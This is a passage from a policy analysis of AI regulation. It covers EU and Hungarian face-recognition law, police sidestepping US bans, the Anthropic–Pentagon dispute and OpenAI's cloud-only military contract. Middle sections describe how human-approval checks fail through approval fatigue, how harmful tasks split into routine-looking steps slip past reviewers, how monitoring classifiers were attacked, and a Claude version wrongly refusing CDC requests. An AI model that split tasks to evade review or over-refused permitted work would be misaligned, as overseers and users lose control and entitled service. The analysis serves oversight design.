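But the test measures how long the person stays, while the usefulness of the result depends on the time window. Waiting defeats the police's aim only if the window closes by the time the person leaves. Otherwise, they can wait and search afterward. Some invented cases show the difference:

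| What the police want | How long the person stays | Time window | Can they wait and still succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To remove a banned fan from a stadium | 2 hours | 2 hours | No |
| To arrest a man who is changing trains | 5 minutes | 45 minutes, until his next stop | Yes |
| To fine people for attending a march | 3 hours | Several months | Yes |

In the second case the police can run a search after ten minutes and meet the man's train. They lose a little time, but he is no safer from arrest than under a live search. A court could still call this search live, because the Commission describes real-time systems as tools for reacting quickly and following people's movements. If judges gave that description more weight than the man's departure from the platform, they would be applying something close to the time test. In the third case the police can wait until the next morning and lose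 nothing.

Marches raise another difficulty, because "the place" could mean a street corner or the whole route. The 2026 Budapest Pride march was due to go from the Opera across the Elisabeth Bridge to a park called Vérmező, according to *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (Czene, 2026). A marcher filmed at the Opera might leave within minutes but spend another two hours in the crowd. If "the place" is only the Opera, police could identify the marcher ten minutes later and make an arrest on the bridge. A court that wants the ban to protect marchers should treat the whole march as one place. Even then, once police disperse the march, a search would no longer clearly be live.

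The Commission says a delay is significant "at least" once the person has probably left, which leaves open whether a shorter delay could also be significant. A police force could argue that a one-hour delay at a three-hour march is significant. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of the ban, but the guidelines don't rule it out.

The guidelines are clearer about still images. If an officer secretly photographs someone with a phone and sends the picture for an immediate search, the Commission says the ban may apply, depending on the circumstances. The EU limit, unlike Detroit's, therefore does not depend on whether police submit a video or a photograph. This became important in the first major dispute about the EU limit.

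### Hungary's automatic comparison

On March 18, 2025, six weeks after the ban took effect, Hungary's parliament passed three amendments within 24 hours. The first banned assemblies that break the child protection law's rule against showing or promoting homosexuality, which in practice meant Pride marches. The second made organizing or attending a banned assembly an infraction, a minor offense. bne IntelliNews' *Opposition lights smoke flares, sings Soviet anthem in parliament* put the maximum fine at 200,000 forints, or about €500. The third let the police use face recognition for all infractions, where previously they could use it only for those punishable by jail.

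EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis by a network of digital rights groups, sets out how the police can identify someone under the amended law. In the older, standard procedure, they send a picture to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. Experts there run the search, and the institute reports a match only if two of them independently agree on it. For infractions and identity checks, the police can use a faster procedure called automatic comparison:

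1. An officer connects directly to the institute's system and submits a still image.
2. The software converts the face into a biometric template, a numerical description of its features.
3. It compares the template with a register of templates made from identity cards, passports and driver's licenses, and from criminal and asylum records where they exist.
4. It returns codes for the five closest matches.
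5. The police decide which match may be the suspect.
6. They use its code to request the person's photograph from the government database that holds it.

The system analyzes each image separately and takes no video feed. Police in Hungary commonly film demonstrations, and EDRi understands that they take the images from this footage. An officer could film a march, extract a frame and receive five possible matches while the person in the frame was still marching. Filming and searching a still image are separate steps, but together they can achieve much the same result as live face recognition.

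EDRi argues that this amounts to live use. The direct connection lets police identify someone in the crowd without a significant delay, and the Hungarian law does not require them to wait until the march is over. A system that produces the same result as a live camera should count as live use, because the drafters of the AI Act did not want the classification to depend on technical details. EDRi also points to Recital 32, which justifies the ban partly by the fear that constant surveillance will deter people from assembling.

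The Hungarian police could argue that submitting a frame from a recording counts as later identification. Recital 17 describes later identification as using pictures or footage that existed before anyone used the system on the people shown, and any frame exists before an officer submits it. That reading would make the words about short delays almost pointless, so a court would probably reject it for a frame one minute old, but it would be much harder to reject for a frame from the previous day.

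The dispute therefore depends largely on when the police run their searches, which EDRi did not know. It filed a freedom of information request to check its assumptions, including that officers could connect to the system during a march. Its analysis makes a strong case that police could use the system illegally, but a weaker one that the Hungarian law itself breaks the ban, since the ban covers the use of a system and the law also permits searches a week later. Biometric Update's headline, *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*, presents it as settled that the law permits live recognition.

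A second disagreement concerns the fifth condition. The AI Act defines law enforcement mainly by reference to criminal offenses, and Hungary classes attendance at a banned march as an infraction, which is less than a crime. EDRi replies that EU courts consider the nature of the offense and its penalty rather than its national label, and that a fine meant as punishment can be enough. It adds that organizing a banned assembly is a crime in Hungary, with up to a year in prison, and that cameras looking for the organizers also capture everyone else. EDRi also argues that excluding infractions would be absurd, because people suspected of trivial offenses would have less protection than people suspected of serious ones. This argument is hard to answer, because a government could otherwise escape the ban on live searches, and the police rules for later searches, by downgrading an offense to an infraction.

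The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, considers using face recognition for any petty offense, whatever its gravity, a disproportionate restriction of the right to data protection. This objection applies whether the police identify people live or a week later.

The European Commission said in 2025 that it was assessing the amendments. It had reached no finding by June 28, when Budapest Pride took place despite a police ban. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the AI Act's bans, so a complaint about the Hungarian police would normally go to a Hungarian regulator first. The Commission can bring a country before the EU's highest court, but that can take a decade, as it did in the case about Ireland's forests.

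### After the 2025 march

More than 100,000 people joined the 2025 march, according to the Washington Blade (2026), and the police announced in July that they would not penalize attendees. Viktor Orbán's government lost the April 2026 election. That month, the EU's highest court ruled that the part of the child protection law that the assembly ban relied on violated EU law. In June, Mandiner's *Karácsony Gergely fellélegezhet, az NGO-k ünnepelnek* (2026) reported that the charges over the 2025 marches had been dropped, including those against Budapest's mayor.

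The police allowed the 2026 march, but the law had not changed. Nine days before the march, six civil society groups asked the new government to repeal the assembly ban and restore the face recognition law to its earlier form, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). They also asked for a public consultation on how serious an offense should be before police may use the technology. Such a threshold would limit face recognition by its purpose, regardless of whether the search is live.

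In October parliament removed the restrictions on LGBTQ content from the child protection law (Meduza, *Hungary's parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ 'propaganda' restrictions*, 2026). This took away much of the basis for banning Pride. But the bill, which the government had submitted in September, amended six laws (Ancsy, *Benyújtotta a kormány a gyermekek jogainak és biztonságának megerősítését célzó törvényjavaslatot*, 2026), and the laws on assembly, infractions and face recognition were not among them. A separate policing bill with dozens of amendments went to public consultation in November (Magyar Hírlap, *Társadalmi egyeztetés lesz a rendészeti törvénycsomagról*, 2026), and it would be a natural place to narrow the face recognition power.

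Hungary's marchers are now protected more by an election and a court ruling on a different law than by the AI Act's ban. If a later government found another reason to ban an assembly, the police could use the same six steps to identify people who attended, unless parliament had repealed those steps.

### When someone else runs the search

Several American cities have banned or restricted police use of face recognition, whether live or not. Officers there have split the task between organizations. A police department that is not allowed to run the software shares a suspect's photograph with an organization that is.

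San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, and Austin did the same in 2020. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported, based on police records, that officers in both cities had asked other agencies to run searches for them. Austin's police had received results from the nearby town of Leander at least 13 times. In one exchange an officer confirmed that the pictures showed the right man, who was later charged with assault. San Francisco's police had made at least five requests, none of which produced a match.

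Getting around a ban took only an email to a neighboring town. These were investigations of past crimes, so waiting a few hours for the answer made little difference. The bans probably reduced the number of searches, since 13 in about four years is few for a city of nearly a million people. But the records may be incomplete, because an officer who gets around a ban has a reason not to write it down.

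San Francisco's lawmakers had foreseen that police might ask others to run searches for them. Their ordinance forbids city departments to obtain information from face recognition as well as to use the software, and a police spokesman told the *Post* that the requests had violated it. The city imposed no consequences on the department. In New Orleans, by contrast, the police dismissed complaints by arguing that asking someone else to search was not a "use". A ban that also covers obtaining results is clearly better worded, but enforcing it still requires someone to check police emails for such requests.

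Even San Francisco's wording leaves a gap, because it excuses departments that receive a result they did not request. The *San Francisco Chronicle* reported in 2020 that a regional intelligence center had run a search on a picture from a police bulletin and sent back a name. The police said they had not asked for it. Lawmakers could hardly stop officers from receiving unsolicited results, but they could require departments to log each one and forbid them to rely on it in an arrest.

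The New Orleans case also shows that outsourcing doesn't have to be slow. The *Post* reported in May 2025 that for about two years the city's private camera network had sent automatic alerts to officers' phones when it recognized someone on a watch list. The city's rules allowed face recognition only in searches for specific suspects in violent crimes, through a state center where examiners checked the results. The alerts avoided both that check and the delay of going through the center. The police chief paused them in April, after the newspaper began asking about them.

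The EU ban would prevent some of these arrangements. It binds police everywhere in the EU, so no neighboring town is free to run a live search for them. It also covers private bodies that act on behalf of the police, such as a sports federation that handles match security under police instructions. However, the Commission says a body counts as acting on behalf of the police only if they supervise it and instruct it on all major aspects of the work. A network that chose its own cameras and watch list and phoned the police whenever it found someone could claim to be acting for itself.

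In Europe that network would still be subject to data protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Dutch regulator, in a case about the face search company Clearview AI, rejected an interest in fighting crime as a legal basis for processing biometric data. A gap in one law matters less when another law covers it, but American cities often have no such second law.

### Is live identification worse?

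The AI Act gives two main reasons for treating live use more strictly. First, people who feel constantly watched may stay away from public gatherings. Second, live use has immediate effects and leaves little chance to check or correct a result.

An invented example illustrates the argument about errors. Suppose cameras at a festival scan 50,000 people and wrongly match one in a thousand with a watch list, giving officers 50 false alarms. With live use, officers have perhaps three minutes to act on each alarm before the person disappears into the crowd, so they will stop many innocent people. If they search the recording the next day, an examiner can spend ten minutes on each alarm and finish in a little over eight hours, and the mistakes the examiner catches won't lead to anyone being stopped.

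But a delay only allows time for a check and doesn't guarantee one. Detroit's police arrested Robert Williams over a false match more than a year after the theft. Hungary's standard procedure requires two experts to agree, but its automatic one lets the police choose among five candidates, whether they do so during the march or a month later. If errors are the main concern, lawmakers should require a check. The AI Act partly does this for live use, where two trained people must separately confirm a match before the police act on it.

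Critics think the argument about deterrence shows that the EU has put the line between live and later identification in the wrong place. Verfassungsblog argues that later identification may be more intrusive, because police have more footage and more time to analyze it. People may also fear being identified months after a public event. Someone who could be fined €500 for marching has little reason to care whether the police identify them during the march or the following week.

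Turnout in Budapest does not show whether face recognition deters people from marching. The organizers of the 2025 march estimated the crowd at 350,000 to 400,000, according to Czene, although everyone there risked a fine. HVG's *Itt vannak a legjobb képek* (2026) reports that the organizers of the next march, which the police allowed, counted at least 50,000. HVG attributes much of the 2025 turnout to anger at the government, and no one could count the teachers or civil servants who stayed at home because they had more to lose.

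The size of the crowd may have offered some protection. If an officer needed one minute to choose among the five candidates for each face, identifying 100,000 marchers would take about 1,667 hours, or just over four weeks for ten officers working 40 hours a week. If software made the choice, officers would spend almost no time on it. Keeping the footage longer also helps the police, because half as many officers can do the same work in twice the time. On December 1, 2026, Hungary's interior minister announced that recordings of police actions would be kept for 60 days, double the previous period, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Pósfai Gábor* (2026). Such recordings can help people who complain about an officer's conduct, but they may also show bystanders' faces.

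Live identification lets police stop an organizer on the way to a march, follow someone from street to street or arrest a speaker before the speech. They can't do these things with the next day's recording, so a ban on live use gives real protection against them. Critics are right that the ban gives almost no protection against fines, dismissals or a list of names, but that is a better reason to add a limit on later searches than to drop the limit on live ones.

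The EU attempts such a limit in Article 26(10), which forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime. The Hungarian case shows that a government can create this link by making attendance a crime. Detroit's rule against searching for people based solely on their part in a "lawful event" has the same weakness, because an event stops being lawful when the authorities ban it. Lawmakers could instead forbid the police to identify anyone merely for attending a peaceful assembly, even if the authorities had not allowed it. The police could still search the footage for a person who threw a bottle.

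## Bans on autonomous action: human approval and cloud-only deployment

A ban on live face recognition gives police time to check a match but doesn't require them to. Two other interface limits are meant to keep a person involved. One requires a human to approve each action an AI system proposes. The other keeps the AI model on distant servers, away from the device that acts. In 2026 the US military and two AI companies publicly disagreed about whether limits like these could keep AI models out of autonomous weapons.

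### The autonomous loop

An AI system works in an autonomous loop when it acts, observes the result and uses it to choose its next action, without waiting for a person. For example, a coding agent edits a program, runs it, reads the error message and edits again. A self-guided drone films the ground, picks out a vehicle, steers toward it and films again. The loop lets a system correct its own mistakes, but one misjudgment can also affect many later actions before anyone notices.

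An approval requirement prevents an agent from acting on a choice until a person approves it. Cloud-only deployment keeps the model on a server, away from any motor or trigger, so something else has to carry its answer to a machine that can act on it. A user can defeat the approval requirement by approving everything, and can defeat cloud-only deployment by connecting the server to the machine over a network.

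### How long each approval can take

A reviewer who works for eight hours without a break has 28,800 seconds. Dividing that by the number of actions gives the maximum average review time per action.

| Actions a day | Seconds for each, with one reviewer | Reviewers needed for one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 288 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 21 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 209 |

If reviewers earn $40 an hour, a one-minute review costs 67 cents, and reviewing 10,000 actions a day costs about $6,700. That may be more than the AI system costs to run, so the company has a strong reason to make reviewers go faster. A rule that requires only that a human approve each action allows this. The company can go from 100 actions a day to 10,000 with the same reviewer and still comply.

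Approval takes time, so the time test from live face recognition also applies here. If an action is useful only within two seconds and a person needs thirty to assess it, requiring a person to assess each action before approving it rules out the use. In practice, users will be tempted to approve such actions in advance, by category, and the automated loop will then run without anyone assessing each action.

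### What people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. According to Flowhat (2026), a technology blog, Anthropic said in March 2026 that users approved 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

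A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. To measure how well people review, a study has to include commands that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software showed the tester one clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

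Anthropic also ran the commands through "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action in place of the user. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands. If the testers had reviewed everything as well, the two together would have stopped 89.6%.

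Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because agents are worth more to customers when they interrupt less. The testers also had nothing at stake, and a programmer protecting a company's only database would probably check more carefully. But many programmers seem to have stopped checking too, judging by Anthropic's data from ordinary use. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had set rules approving some commands in advance, and nearly all the rules were broad enough to let through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

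People pay more attention when they see a whole task. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of the requests to approve a single action. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, since a programmer may prefer another design, but the gap is large. A harmful task can be split into steps that each look routine, so a reviewer who approves them one at a time may never see anything to refuse. Requiring approval of the plan and of any departure from it would give reviewers fewer decisions and more reason to think about each.

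### Real review and a formal click

A review is real if the reviewer would have stopped the action if it had been wrong. The reviewer needs enough time, enough information to recognize a mistake, and the authority to refuse without suffering for it. Someone who lacks any of these can still click "approve", which satisfies the wording of most approval rules. Clicking it also doesn't change the system's purpose, a point made in EU guidance.

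Regulators could test whether reviewers are really checking actions, as Anthropic did, by planting some that they should refuse. A rule could then require reviewers to catch, say, 80% of the planted actions, regardless of the number of clicks. This would work well for deleting a database, where everyone agrees on the right answer, but less well for refusing a loan, where two careful bankers may disagree about the same applicant. For decisions like loans, a cap on reviews per hour would at least give reviewers time to read the file.

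Anthropic's results also suggest that the reviewer might not need to be a person. The classifier was far better than the testers at preventing destroyed databases, and a company could have its staff review only the cases it flags. But even a perfect classifier could not replace a person where the harm is in the manner of access, as with a loan applicant who is entitled to a human hearing. Attackers can also look for weaknesses in a classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's with synthetic examples, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic recommends that people check high-stakes changes to working systems.

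Military operators have the same problem, with less time for each decision. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each proposes an action every ten seconds. The operator then has half a second for each proposal, which is too little time to look at a picture and decide whether it shows a missile launcher or a school bus.

### What Pentagon policy requires

The Pentagon's policy on such weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The January 2023 version, which is at issue in the current dispute, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a standard in Kennedy's sense, and the US government has said in UN talks that it doesn't mean manual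 control of the weapon. A commander who decides when, where and why to launch an autonomous weapon may already have exercised the necessary judgment.

Most of the directive's requirements apply before anyone fires the weapon. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for new instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

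The directive therefore resembles approval of a plan more than approval of each step. That is defensible, because months of testing by specialists may reveal more than an operator can notice in half a second. But it offers less protection when conditions change after the tests. It also means a contract may forbid very little if it bans autonomous use only where Pentagon policy requires human control.

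### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work came to allow offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin recounts the negotiations over these two limits on use in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

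In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, continued to exchange drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

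Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but told the company to accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its models without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

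The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* describes the final day of the talks, based on a source familiar with them. The Pentagon had offered to promise not to use Claude for either purpose, but it kept adding phrases such as "as appropriate", which would have let it decide when the promise applied. That Friday morning it offered to remove them. In the afternoon Anthropic learned that the Pentagon still wanted to analyze bulk data about Americans, which could include their search histories, movements and card payments. Anthropic refused, and the talks collapsed.

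President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. But on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case

In a public statement, Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and said that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The statement is insulting, but it rests on a serious argument about authority. Congress makes the laws that bind the military, and voters can remove a president who misuses it, but they have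 no comparable power over a company's terms of service.

In his memo supporting the designation, Michael objected that Anthropic wanted to restrict the military beyond what the law required, and he accused the company of seeking "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the two sides gave very different accounts of a discussion about a hypothetical nuclear strike on the United States.

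If Anthropic did propose phone calls, Michael was right to object to them for missile defense. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a ten-minute call would take a third of that time. But this is a reason to write the exception for missile defense into the contract in advance. It has little bearing on a request to analyze Americans' card payments, which can wait a week. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations apart from its usage policy.

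In an account that Pirate Wires published, Michael also accused Anthropic of leaking the negotiations to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who dislike Trump. He said the leaks focused on the two most frightening issues the sides had discussed.

### Does an autonomous weapon need the model on board?

During the talks, negotiators considered keeping Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons themselves. Anthropic turned this down. Hours after its talks collapsed, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that relied on a very similar arrangement. OpenAI argues that its cloud-only deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons, "as this would require edge deployment". Set out in full, the argument runs:

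1. A fully autonomous weapon has to run its AI model on the weapon itself.
2. Under the agreement, the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only in the cloud.
3. Therefore the Pentagon cannot use them to power a fully autonomous weapon.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is true of some weapons. If an enemy jams its radio link, a drone that needs a distant server to find its target is useless. Some actions must also happen faster than a server can respond. But a weapon's task has several steps, and most of them leave plenty of time. If it takes three seconds to send a picture to the server, run the model and return an instruction, a drone flying at 20 meters a second travels 60 meters in that time.

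| Step | Time available | Can a model in the cloud do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search pictures of a region for missile launchers | Hours | Yes |
| Choose which parked launcher to strike | Ten minutes | Yes |
| Send the drone to the launcher's location | One minute | Yes |
| Steer onto a moving truck over the last 100 meters | Five seconds, with many corrections each second | No, but simple tracking software on the drone can |

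No person appears in the table. The model in the cloud chooses whom to attack, and software on the drone, which need not come from OpenAI, completes the attack. This is an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, even though the drone carries no OpenAI model. Cloud-only deployment stops the Pentagon from putting the whole task on the drone, but the Pentagon can still split it between the drone and the server. Joining the two parts requires a reliable connection, which armies want for other reasons anyway.

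According to The Atlantic, Anthropic rejected the cloud proposal for much the same reason. It regarded the boundary between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient", because mesh networks on the battlefield can link drones to cloud data centers. The military will also want to keep drones connected to the most powerful models, since a better connection makes them more intelligent. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet that quotes the article at length, adds that the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability aims partly to bring computing closer to the fighting. If a server in Virginia makes battlefield decisions, the source said, its location is "a distinction without much difference".

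This source seems to have known Anthropic's side of the talks best, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the reasoning doesn't depend on trusting the source. OpenAI's own red line forbids using its technology to "direct" autonomous weapons, and a model can do that from another continent.

OpenAI's second premise depends on what counts as the cloud. The company's published contract clauses don't define the term or mention the cloud-only condition, which OpenAI describes separately. A rack of servers on a warship could run the same software as a commercial data center. If that counts as cloud, the model could be a few hundred meters from the weapons it directs, with a delay of milliseconds and a link that is much harder to jam. A definition would need to cover what the server connects to as well as where it is. For example, the contract could forbid any automatic path from the model's output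 to a weapon's controls.

Cloud-only deployment still excludes weapons that must work without a connection, and it prevents an enemy from recovering a copy of the model from a crashed drone. It also lets OpenAI observe how people use the model, which is the basis of the company's next argument.

### Classifiers and cleared staff

In addition to deploying only in the cloud, OpenAI runs classifiers, which it can update at any time, to check how the military uses its models. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will also be "in the loop". OpenAI says this setup lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, and contrasts it with the approach of companies that rely mainly on usage policies.

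The contrast with Anthropic's earlier deployment is fair. Claude's military version scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the software could not block anything. A purpose limit that the provider cannot check depends entirely on the customer's good faith.

The protection OpenAI's classifiers add depends on what they can recognize. Requests to find vehicles in a picture, rank them by military value and give the coordinates of the first are all ordinary intelligence work. The text is the same whether an analyst reads the answer or a program forwards it to a drone. The pattern of use might reveal the program, since an analyst would not send a request every three seconds all night. But the provider would have to look for that pattern and know what the military had connected to the model.

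Monitoring requires both classifiers and staff. Suppose, for illustration, that military users send 200,000 requests a day and 20 cleared employees each spend four hours reading them. The employees have 1.4 seconds for each request. If a classifier picks out the most suspicious 0.5%, they have nearly five minutes for each of those, which is enough for real review, but they never see the requests the classifier misses.

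OpenAI also hasn't published what its staff can do about a request they object to. It says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but that would be a drastic response to a single doubtful request. It claims "full discretion" over its safeguards, but the contract lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, so each side could cite a sentence in its favor if a classifier blocked a lawful request. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater." He was a rival writing within hours of losing the work, and his judgment is too harsh if the classifiers can block requests and the staff can see enough to investigate.

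The arrangement also fits badly with the Pentagon's reasons for excluding Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable its model or change the model's behavior during a military operation, although the company had no access to deployed models. OpenAI runs the safeguards around its models and can change them while the military is using the system, so it has much more of the power that Michael feared.

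### The purposes the contract excludes

OpenAI's contract also limits what the system can be used for, and such limits would cover a task split between server and drone if they were broad enough. The weapons clause says that the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Without that condition, the clause would forbid the use that the cloud-only argument overlooks, in which a model on a server directs an autonomous drone. The condition narrows the ban to uses that another rule already forbids. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, not human control of each strike, so the Pentagon could approve an autonomous weapon under the directive and argue that the clause didn't apply.

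The word "independently" leaves another gap, because a model arguably isn't directing a weapon independently if an operator clicks to confirm each target, even if the operator has only half a second for each click.

OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so a later government couldn't loosen the limits by rewriting those laws or policies. The published text does give the directive's date. Tying the contract to that version helps protect against a weaker directive later, but it can't add a requirement that the 2023 version lacks.

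The surveillance terms changed within days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring with some constraint. On March 2 OpenAI announced an additional clause barring the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The clause expressly covers tracking people through personal data that the government buys, which addresses part of the bulk data problem that ended Anthropic's talks. The Pentagon also confirmed a user limit: its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

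The word "intentionally" matters most when the surveillance is a by-product. If analysts ask the model to find foreign agents in purchased location records covering ten million Americans, it might work out where everyone in the records sleeps, works and worships in order to find the few agents. The analysts could say they had complied, because they never meant to monitor those people. Amodei had warned Michael about this kind of case, writing that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A clause that required the Pentagon to delete such results, or not to produce them, would apply whatever the analysts intended.

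Anthropic's two exclusions were broader than the limits in OpenAI's contract and would have covered both the split drone task and the unintended surveillance, but Anthropic couldn't detect a violation. OpenAI can detect at least some violations of its own contract. Neither company obtained a stronger agreement that combined Anthropic's exclusions with OpenAI's access to the logs.

### Two courts disagree

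Anthropic sued twice on March 9 because the Pentagon had designated it under two statutes. In the California case, Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic in late August. She held that the government had punished the company for criticizing the government's views on AI, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into military systems. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could try to cut Anthropic off from every agency and contractor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

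The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other statute. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, worried that AI models are unpredictable. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on September 25, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

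Anthropic can't shut down a model it has delivered, but the danger Katsas described doesn't depend on a shutdown, because a model can also refuse requests as a result of its training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Any model trained to refuse some requests could do the same, including OpenAI's. The two purpose limits in Anthropic's contract were promises by the Pentagon and couldn't themselves stop the software from working.

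The two sides kept some contact while they were fighting in court. Lin's order cites news reports from April that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a model Anthropic offered for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, or the Supreme Court intervenes, the Pentagon may continue to exclude Anthropic under the statute that the D.C. Circuit considered.

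## Limits on purpose and the problem of proving it

Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to accept two limits on purpose. These would have covered a drone task split between a server and a weapon, but Anthropic had no way to detect the split. Limits on purpose often cover a split task but leave no way to detect the split, in civilian law as well as in military contracts.

### Why a purpose survives splitting

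Suppose a landlord's contract with an AI provider forbids him to screen tenants with its model. He asks the model to extract the incomes from 30 applications, then to summarize the references, then to sort a table in which he has entered the results. He never asks which tenant to accept, but each of the three requests breaks the limit because he made it in order to choose a tenant.

The argument for purpose limits generalizes from cases like this:

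1. A purpose limit forbids people to use a system toward a certain end.
2. Dividing a task changes the steps but not the end the user is working toward.
3. Therefore every step still serves the forbidden end, and splitting doesn't make any of them legal.

A limit on using AI for tenant screening covers every request made for that purpose, however small, whereas a ten-page limit on translations stops applying once the user splits the document into short enough pieces. The purpose limit still applies if the pieces become easier to join, because it never depended on joining being hard.

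The argument shows that the landlord broke the limit, but the limit protects tenants only if three further things are true.

- Someone can prove the purpose. The landlord's requests look just like those of an accountant who is tidying a client's files.
- Someone in the chain has the purpose. If the landlord hires three freelancers to do one step each, he has it and they may not. In a large company, managers may come to rely on a tool's output bit by bit until it decides who gets a flat, although nobody ever planned that.
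- The law or contract reaches that person. If it binds only the provider, the landlord can do as he likes.

### How the EU defines an intended purpose

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem of proof by relying on documents. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A regulator therefore doesn't have to guess what anyone was thinking. The act deals separately with "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses outside the intended purpose that a provider could have predicted.

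A system's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. Annex III of the act lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document the systems and make human oversight possible.

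The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, shows that a program's classification can depend on who uses it and why. A program that compares CVs with a job description is high-risk if recruiters use it to rank applicants. If an applicant uses such a program to improve a CV, and only the applicant sees the advice, that use isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

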